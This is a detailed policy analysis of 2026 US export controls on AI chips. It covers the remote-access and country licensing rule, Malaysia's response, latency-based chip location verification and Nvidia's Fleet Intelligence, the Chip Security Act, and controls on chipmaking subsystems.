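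Smugglers have used American companies before, as in Operation Gatekeeper. The exemption makes an American front company more useful to them, because it can now receive chips in Malaysia without the license a Malaysian front company would need. Monthly reports should help BIS notice a suspicious newcomer, but only after the chips have shipped.

American companies get no such exemption from the control on remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia needs a license to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. This would matter for a deal like Oracle's with Tencent, which reportedly involved 100,000 advanced chips. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H200, the total would be more than 130 times the threshold.

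### Chip foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A company that can neither buy nor rent good chips might design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them, as Huawei is suspected of doing through Sophgo. The November rule leaves foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to overcome BIS's 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. The change affects designers that BIS has not approved or authorized if they or their ultimate parents are based in a place where AI chips need a license. Because those places now include the five countries, a Chinese company will find it harder to order chips through a new design firm in Singapore. Legitimate Singaporean and Malaysian designers will also have more to prove, even for chips unrelated to AI.

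BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement for chips, several license exceptions, and the control on the weights of certain advanced models not released to the public. This changed little in practice, but exporters no longer have to work out which parts of the printed regulations to disregard.

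BIS kept two pieces: a license exception related to chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new country controls depend on that reach. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many servers go from there to Southeast Asia without passing through the United States. BIS can require a license for such a shipment because the chips are the product of American technology.

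### Who wrote the rule

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a few days before publication that Commerce was completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. When the rule came out, Commerce took little of the credit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence" in government documents.)

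Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The statement came two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. Treasury may have insisted on the credit, or Commerce may have wanted exporters and Beijing to know whose idea the rule was. Either way, the credit suggests that the push for tighter controls came from outside the bureau responsible for them.

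Exporters have to obey the rule whoever drafted it, because Commerce issued it under its own legal authority. But BIS will process the applications, read the monthly reports and decide which data centers to investigate. If the bureau's leaders are unenthusiastic about a rule that others wrote for them, case-by-case review gives them plenty of room to be lenient.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 and that analysts expect closer scrutiny of AI chips to slow the sector's growth. The government still told data centers to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved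 projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements.

Two days after the rule became public, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still wanted to know how the licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centers that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Both questions were central to the rule. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes a similar demand for guidance and support on behalf of companies.

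Malaysia also began reviewing past shipments for illegal reexports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). But on December 1, Johari said the authorities lacked proper records of who in Malaysia was buying the chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had therefore asked the United States for the importers' names. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that he told parliament this was necessary to stop illegal reexports to China.

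BIS should soon have many of those names, because exporters must put them in license applications or monthly reports. License applications are confidential, so BIS would have to decide to share the names. It would have good reason to, because Malaysian customs officers can open a container or enter a building far more easily than an American official can. BIS has also threatened penalties against countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and new license requirements, but these threats would do little if the governments can't identify the companies they are supposed to stop.

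Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating than his minister. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. BIS did almost the reverse, exempting American companies from the country license and requiring one for everyone else. Anwar can't exempt other investors, because the controls apply to the chips wherever they go, but he can decide how much his officials help enforce them.

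### Checking who uses the chips

The control on rented chips is harder to enforce than an ordinary export control, which covers shipments that happen once and leave paperwork. A data center can take on a Chinese customer at any time without moving a machine or filing a customs form, so compliance depends on what it does every day.

BIS expects exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who indirectly owns or controls them. Large cloud companies already check customers' identities and keep billing records, and they have a lot to lose from a violation. A smaller operator may know only that its customer is a Singaporean company that pays on time from a Singaporean bank account. If a Chinese developer is behind that company, the operator might never find out, and a less honest operator might deliberately avoid finding out.

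An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but to find out who is using them, the inspector would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of which accounts used which machines. BIS can demand such records as a condition of a license. Getting them from companies that never applied for one is harder. BIS's published list of overseas officers includes a post in only one of the five countries, Singapore.

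The rule should still deter the largest and most visible deals. A Chinese technology company that wants 50,000 chips in one place needs a big data center, a lot of electricity and usually a well-known partner that answers to banks and shareholders. These arrangements are hard to hide, and before November many had no reason to be secret because they were legal. Small rentals through front companies will probably continue.

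### The rule against the plan's goals

Legally renting chips in overseas data centers isn't diversion, and most such rentals were legal until November 2026. The data center rule therefore does more for the White House's underlying aim of denying adversaries access to advanced computing power than for any recommendation in the plan. It is the administration's clearest move toward that aim since July 2025, while the decision to license H200 sales works against it.

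The five-country requirement follows the plan's text more closely. The White House wanted officials to identify the countries through which smugglers divert chips and suggested using the findings to expand end-use monitoring there. BIS has named five such countries, but it chose to require licenses and announced no additional inspections with the rule. Licenses may work better than inspections against companies that fill warehouses with replica servers, because BIS can refuse the sale before there is anything to inspect. However, someone still has to check whether applicants are telling the truth, and the plan's recommendation on monitoring remains unfulfilled.

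Nothing in the law required the 16-month wait. BIS could have issued the rule without a new act of Congress and without asking for comments first, as it eventually did. The rule is already in force, and BIS will take comments on it until January 19, 2027. Companies had expected a rule on remote access for some time, and BIS had described the gap it closes in published opinions. During the wait, Chinese developers could legally train models on rented chips abroad, and they can keep the weights of every model they finished.

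## Verifying where chips are

Under the AI Action Plan, Commerce, the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Security Council (NSC) are to explore location verification with industry. Officials could check where a chip is a year after it ships by sending inspectors, relying on the owner's statement, using data from inventory software, or timing how long the chip takes to respond to a server in a known place.

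### Inspections, returned chips and owners' records

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys methods that BIS could start using within about a year. It rates on-site inspection as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. An inspector also has to know which chips should be in the building. BIS can tell from license files and export filings how many chips a customer has received over time, but its general record-keeping rules don't require data centers to keep an inventory. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" do have to keep one, and they report twice a year.

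Comparing serial numbers with a list isn't enough, as the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that machines run and that nobody has tampered with the labels. The strongest check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which an empty case with the right label can't do. Even this check works only at sites inspectors know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular nuclear facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program.

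Inspecting a data center by video costs less than visiting it. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera around the site. Asking the employee to open a specific rack or hold up a code makes it harder to pass off a recorded or AI-generated video as live.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is missing and BIS requests $n$ of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

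$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a buyer had secretly sent away a tenth of its chips, 30 requests would have about a 96 percent chance of catching it. The burden would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing center that had to replace about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake chip, and BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip.

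An owner's attestation, a formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, takes almost no effort to produce. It provides some evidence when it comes from a large American cloud company that controls its own buildings and faces penalties for lying to BIS, but none when it comes from a front company.

Data centers already use inventory software to monitor each chip's temperature, power use and performance. The software can also list which chips are connected. This list can show officials that a chip is running on the owner's network, but not which country it is in.

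### How a response time limits distance

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a signal takes sets a limit on how far it has gone. A manufacturer or regulator can use this to check a chip's location:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only that chip holds, and sends it back.
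3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm which chip responded.
4. Software converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

If the signal travels at speed $v$, the whole exchange takes time $t$ and the chip needs at least time $c$ to produce its signature, the greatest possible distance is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,(t - c)}{2}.$$

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, at most 8 remain for travel and the limit falls to 800 km.

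The chip is usually much closer than the limit. If it is 300 km away, for example, the cable might follow a 500 km route. The signal would take 5 milliseconds to travel there and back, and network equipment could add another 5. The landmark would measure 10 milliseconds, which would show only that the chip was within 1,000 km.

Extra delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer, so a fast response proves that the chip is nearby. A slow response proves very little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route could have caused it. The landmark can therefore repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result.

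The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary fiber. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip would allow a distance of 1,500 km. A regulator that wants certainty has to use the higher speed and accept a looser limit.

### Where the landmark stands and which chip responds

A 10-millisecond round trip may or may not rule out a location in China, depending on where the landmark is. The table gives the approximate distance from each of three cities to the nearest part of China's mainland or its large coastal islands, and the longest round-trip time that would rule out a location there.

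| Landmark in | Distance to China | Longest round trip at 200 km per millisecond | Longest round trip at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms | 13.0 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |

A chip that responds to the Singapore landmark in 10 milliseconds can't be in China at either speed. One that responds to the Bangkok landmark in the same time could be in Thailand or southern China. A landmark in Taipei would have to be close to the data center and directly connected to it to get a response fast enough to be useful.

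Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each one. Software can also estimate the chip's most likely position. These estimates are more precise than the distance limits, but they don't rely on physics alone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes difficulties with triangulation and suggests comparing new measurements with historical data for each landmark. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of chip location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but central Hong Kong is only about 20 miles from Shenzhen.

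This depends on knowing which chip responded. Without a signature, anyone could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark and have it respond in the chip's place. The random number prevents someone from using a stored response. But if someone copied the key out of the chip, another device could respond for it. Whoever controlled a landmark could also falsify the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of where each chip should be and a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries. These would make cheating harder but not impossible.

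A chip that is switched off or in a box can't respond to a location check. In the Super Micro case, the servers that allegedly went on to China may never have been turned on in Southeast Asia. Verification could still have helped if every chip had to respond within, say, 30 days of delivery. The missed deadline would have come after the servers had left, but about two months before the audit in which the company's compliance team allegedly counted replicas.

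### Trials and costs

A small team of generalist software engineers has already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that they built the prototype in a few weeks with readily available software. At least some exported chips may therefore need only new software, but the prototype doesn't show how well the method would withstand smugglers trying to defeat it.

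Estimates of how long a full system would take have shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years and called the method "relatively low precision". About a year later, Avellar and Grunewald included it among the methods that could be working in roughly one year. They cited estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The highest annual figure is the price of about 420 H200s at $30,000 each.

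### What the executive branch did

On August 5, 2025, two weeks after the plan came out, a senior official said the United States was exploring better ways to track chips and described discussions about "the types of software or physical changes you could make" (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory verification, also cites Michael Kratsios, head of OSTP, as confirming that the administration was acting.

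No formal step has come to light since then. Commerce, OSTP and the NSC are not known to have requested public comments on location verification or piloted it, and BIS is not known to have made it a condition of any license.

The Commerce Department has had opportunities to pursue location verification. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that anti-diversion software be tested in Malaysia (Cotton 2025). Chips with the software could clear customs faster, which would give buyers a reason to accept it. There is no public sign that Commerce took up the idea. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then left location reporting out of the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. BIS put Malaysia and four other countries under a license requirement that November, but its announcement didn't mention location verification.

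Officials may have held private talks with chipmakers, which would leave little trace. The August 2025 statement did nothing for the plan's aim of making sure that chips were not in countries of concern, though it may satisfy the plan's loose wording. The first known requirement to use location-verification technology came from Nvidia.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia developed its own location software in 2025 and demonstrated it privately before release. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional update for monitoring the performance of large numbers of chips. The software relies on the chips' security features and the delay in their communication with servers that Nvidia runs.

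Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). For almost a year, installation was optional, so customers who wanted to hide where their chips were had no reason to install it.

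In late 2026, Nvidia began pressing cloud companies to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that, like Megaspeed, mainly rent out AI chips. The announcement came a week after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and three days before Jensen Huang testified to senators, so political pressure probably played a part. Nvidia didn't say officials had asked for the requirement, and Voltgrid News reports it gave no start date.

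The software can show that a particular chip was switched on, connected and in roughly a certain place at a certain time. Nvidia says it lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Customers would therefore prove their chips' location when BIS audited them, and Nvidia didn't announce a continuous feed of data to the government. The software would still make audits much harder to fool, because a replica server can't produce a genuine chip's signature and an inspector could look into every chip that had stopped responding.

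BIS would have to trust Nvidia as well as the customer, because Nvidia writes the software and runs the servers that measure the delay. Nvidia has a commercial interest in its customers passing their audits, though it risks penalties and political trouble if they turn out to be smugglers. BIS could reduce this dependence by running some landmarks itself or paying an independent organization to run them.

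The requirement doesn't cover American companies or foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a firm that claims to use its servers itself. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is probably a small share of the total, since CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s alone by the end of 2025. The software also can't establish who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia can pass every location test while serving a Chinese customer, and serving that customer may now require a license under the November rule.

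### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the plan's suggestion a legal requirement. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican on the committee, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require Commerce to ensure that exported AI data-center chips have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them to an arms-embargoed country.

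Commerce could choose among four kinds of mechanism and vary its choice by region or company:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- attestations from American-headquartered companies, or others that Commerce considers reliable, that all their chips are accounted for
- response-time checks using a trusted landmark
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't been diverted

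The bill therefore doesn't require every chip to report its location, although people often call it a tracking bill. An American cloud company could comply through attestations, while a new firm in Malaysia might have to use response-time checks. Companies that attest would have to show that they keep continuous, secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal.

Commerce would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue final ones. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, it might not affect any exports until the end of 2027. Huizenga's text also requires a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations. That gives a reluctant department more discretion than the committee's version, which called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

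Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance. It could also choose to keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

The text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, devices that stop a chip from working outside an approved area, or location features that need physical changes to hardware. This makes compliance easier but may limit security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that the H100's existing protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and suggests some safeguards could need new chips. Under Huizenga's version, Commerce would report on stronger mechanisms within two years and could require them later.

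Some supporters of verification think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, given that the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for theirs. Commerce could still make surprise visits or finish its regulations early under the bill, so much would depend on how aggressively its leaders chose to act.

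### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

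Foster's account of a private conversation is weak evidence, because it is unconfirmed and he advocates for the bill. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use such software. Since the largest chipmaker already supplies a basic version, it is hard to argue that one is infeasible.

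A stronger objection is that location verification is untested. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups asked the House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for validation on a global scale a catch-22, because such a test would require the deployment the groups oppose. Fleet Intelligence now provides a limited test, but mostly on customers who chose to install it, which reveals little about how well the system would work against smugglers. Commerce could get better evidence by starting in a few high-risk countries and paying outside experts to try to defeat the system. Huizenga's 210-day study also gives the industry part of the review it asked for.

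### Security, privacy and foreign customers

Nvidia's main security argument in 2025 was that any backdoor or kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia made this statement while Washington was considering tracking requirements. Transformer replies that checking a chip's response time needs neither. A landmark only has to receive a signed number from the chip, without being able to control or disable it. This answers the strongest version of Nvidia's objection, but a smaller risk remains because any new firmware can contain mistakes and someone has to protect the keys.

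Location checks also raise privacy concerns, since data centers may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their equipment is. Supporters reply that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, and that a response time reveals a distance but nothing about what the chip is computing. Companies whose systems aren't connected to the internet could use on-site audits instead. These replies work for the landmark check, but less well for the systems around it. Fleet Intelligence also monitors performance, and the bill would let Commerce keep a record that could include the user of every exported chip. The privacy risk would depend mostly on who could see that information and how long they could keep it.

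Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. China summoned the company over suspected tracking features in the H20 just as Washington began to discuss such features. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* also raises the possibility that other governments will respond by imposing their own tracking requirements.

Verification is supposed to make diverted chips less attractive, so distrust among smugglers' customers would be welcome. But verification would also give licensed Chinese buyers a legitimate reason to prefer a Huawei chip that doesn't communicate with an American company's servers. That drawback mattered less by the end of November 2026, when Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China.

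Buyers in other countries might accept verification if they got something in return. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better protection against smuggling could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners. For a Malaysian data center that now needs a license for each purchase, faster licensing could easily be worth more than keeping its chips' location private.

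## Controls on chipmaking subsystems and components

China also makes its own chips, which location checks on American chips don't cover. Its factories depend on foreign machines, most of them from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, puts their share of the world market at 80 to 85 percent. The AI Action Plan called for Commerce to control the subsystems inside these machines as well, so that Chinese toolmakers couldn't buy the parts and build the machines themselves. As of December 6, 2026, BIS had published no such rule.

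### What goes into an etching machine

Factories build up a chip in layers on a disk of silicon called a wafer. After adding a layer, they usually have to cut a pattern into it, often with a plasma etching machine:

1. Pumps empty a sealed chamber of air.
2. A gas delivery unit lets in small, exact amounts of reactive gas.
3. A generator sends radio-frequency power into the chamber and turns the gas into a plasma, a cloud of electrically charged particles.
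4. An electric field drives the particles onto the wafer, where they remove the material that no mask protects.

During processing, an electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat by electrical attraction and controls its temperature. The toolmaker designs the chamber and the process but buys many subsystems from specialists, who may also sell to the toolmaker's Chinese competitors.

| Subsystem | Some of the suppliers |
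|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (Britain), Ebara (Japan) |
| Gas delivery | Ultra Clean and Ichor (United States), Horiba (Japan) |
| Radio-frequency generator and matching network | MKS and Advanced Energy (United States), Daihen (Japan) |
| Electrostatic chuck | Shinko Electric and NGK Insulators (Japan) |

Some of these parts are hard to make well. Engineers normally design the generator to feed a load with an electrical resistance of 50 ohms, but a plasma may have a resistance of only about 5. Power reflects from a mismatched load, and the reflected share would be

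$$\left(\frac{5-50}{5+50}\right)^2 \approx 0.67.$$

Without a matching network, two-thirds of the power would reflect back toward the generator. The network prevents this by making the plasma look like a 50-ohm load, and it has to keep adjusting as the plasma changes. A Chinese toolmaker that buys a proven generator and network doesn't have to solve this problem itself.

Imported parts also keep existing machines running. Suppose an etching chamber processes 20 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year. If its generator fails and the factory can't replace it, the factory loses 160,000 etching steps a year, even though the generator costs a small fraction of the machine's price.

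Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, depend even more on specialist suppliers. Most lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML gets the light sources for its DUV machines from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, and the optics from Zeiss in Germany. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* lists access to components as one of five things that could help China catch up faster, and describes Chinese companies as especially weak in lithography, measurement and inspection. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, a technology first sold in 2004.

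### The controls in July 2025

BIS already restricted sales of many components when the White House published the plan. McGuire, a former US official, describes four layers of American controls and compares them with the Dutch and Japanese ones.

| Layer | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced machines, to anyone in China | Restricted, along with parts specially designed for them | Largely the same, but some DUV lithography machines remain available |
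| Less advanced machines, to China's advanced factories | Restricted | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at advanced factories | Americans may not provide it | Mostly allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Restricted for the large majority, which are on the Entity List | Allowed, except parts specially designed for restricted machines |

The first layer of controls depends on how an item is classified. Entry 3B001 in the EAR covers equipment for making chips, and 3B002 covers equipment for testing or inspecting them. A part "specially designed" for a listed machine usually needs a license too, but a part also used in ordinary machines often doesn't.

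The second and third layers depend on the factory. BIS defines an advanced factory by the chips it makes. For processors, that means the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or newer. Without a license, an American company can't sell such a factory even a simple machine or send an engineer to repair one.

The EAR also restrict components by end use. An American seller needs a license for any part on BIS's control list if it knows that a Chinese company will use the part to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, whoever the customer is. The gap for American exporters was therefore narrower than the plan's wording suggests. It consisted mainly of sales of parts not on the control list to toolmakers not on the Entity List, and sales in which the exporter didn't know what the part was for.

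The gap was much wider for parts and machines made abroad. American controls normally apply to a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value when it goes to China. A $5 million Japanese machine with $1 million of such parts, or 20 percent, is not covered. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a tougher option, in which Washington would claim control over equipment with any American content.

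BIS adopted something close to that in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. But it exempted about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which it expected to control their own exports. McGuire wants to suspend the exemptions until those countries match the American rules.

McGuire's comparison also casts doubt on the plan's premise that the major machines were already controlled, because Chinese companies could still buy some of the most important ones. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes easy access to older lithography machines as the real threat, because China can use them to make advanced AI chips now. Subsystem controls would mostly affect what Chinese toolmakers can build in later years. They would do little to limit the use of an ASML machine already in Shanghai unless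 they also covered its spare parts.

### What BIS did after the plan

BIS briefly tightened the component controls in September 2025 through the Affiliates Rule, which was not specific to subsystems. The rule kept listed Chinese toolmakers from buying parts through their subsidiaries until BIS suspended it that November. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised companies to use the suspension to find out who owned their customers.

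Members of Congress kept pressing for broader controls. A House subcommittee held a hearing on "chipmaking tools and their subcomponents" on November 20, 2025. One witness was Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan and by then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation (Ball 2025). In February 2026, according to India Weekly, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairmen of the House's China and foreign affairs committees, sent Marco Rubio and Howard Lutnick a bipartisan letter asking for China-wide controls on critical equipment, subcomponents and servicing. Their main reason, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026), was that officials can verify very little about a machine once it is inside the country. A rule that bans sales to one factory but allows them to its neighbor depends on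 such checks.

Later that month Commerce sent the White House a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft concerned exports of AI chips rather than chipmaking subsystems or components, and would have replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce withdrew it in March, and a US official said it had only ever been a draft, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

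The closest thing to new equipment controls came in April 2026, when Commerce wrote privately to at least a handful of companies, telling them to stop sending certain tools and other materials to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, names Lam, Applied Materials and KLA among the likely recipients. At one factory, Fab 6 in Shanghai, Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing to make a few thousand wafers of 7-nanometer chips a month by the end of 2026. The other, 8a, was apparently still under construction.

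These letters probably slowed a particular factory more than a general rule on pumps or generators would have. They take effect at once, and a factory halfway through installing new equipment is easy to disrupt. But they cover only two sites and the companies that received them. Freifeld notes that Hua Hong may be able to replace the American tools with Chinese or other foreign ones, and that the Chinese tools may contain imported subsystems. BIS turned similar letters from 2022 into general rules. It has not always done so under the Trump administration, and by early December it had not published a rule based on the Hua Hong letters.

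The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) missed its September 2026 target for carrying out the AI Action Plan's export control provisions, and its rule that November didn't add controls on chipmaking subsystems. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes them.

### Why there was no subsystem rule

There is no known official explanation for the missing rule, but the trade truce with China is an obvious candidate. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters story from February 2026, describes several measures that the administration shelved before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers. The story shows that officials were holding back security measures to avoid antagonizing Beijing,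 but its examples don't include subsystem controls.

But Commerce sent the Hua Hong letters a few weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, so the administration was evidently willing to restrict some chipmaking equipment during the truce. It may have preferred letters because they are private and easier to withdraw than a published rule, though the news leaked within days.

BIS may also have lacked the staff to regulate subsystems. Witnesses at the November 2025 hearing complained about staffing shortages at the bureau, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Subsystems are awkward to regulate because many have other uses. A vacuum pump, for example, can also serve a solar panel factory or a drug company. Listing pumps by their performance burdens many harmless buyers, while restricting them only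 for chipmaking forces BIS to rely on what the seller knows about the customer. If BIS acts alone, a Japanese or European supplier may take the order.

These difficulties could explain a narrow or slow rule, but not why BIS published no subsystem controls in 16 months, not even on one component that few other industries use, such as the light source of a DUV machine. The most likely reason is that these controls were a low priority, partly because of the truce, but there is no direct evidence that anyone drafted a subsystem rule and then shelved it for Beijing's sake.

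### How much China buys

Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to Reuters' *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear*. The word "Evaded" is misleading, because the story describes the purchases as legal.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reported that four of the five toolmakers had earned 45 percent of their Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 from companies that are now under some kind of US restriction. Some of these companies are only on a Pentagon list or an investment blacklist, which don't prohibit exports, and some of the sales took place before the restrictions. The committee also found that non-American toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies grew substantially as Washington tightened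 its rules on American toolmakers, which is the backfilling that the White House wanted allies to stop.

In 2024, China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year went to Chinese customers. Immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and China needs them to make its best chips. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines and expect them to be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026.

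The trade in components is harder to measure. The totals above cover the big toolmakers but not the specialists that sell pumps and generators to Chinese toolmakers. Customs statistics have a category for parts of chipmaking machines, but it combines spare parts for a Korean company's factory in China with parts for a Chinese toolmaker. Only the parts sold to Chinese toolmakers help China build its own machines. Without better figures, nobody outside the industry can say how much trade a subsystem rule would stop.

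### What the MATCH Act would do

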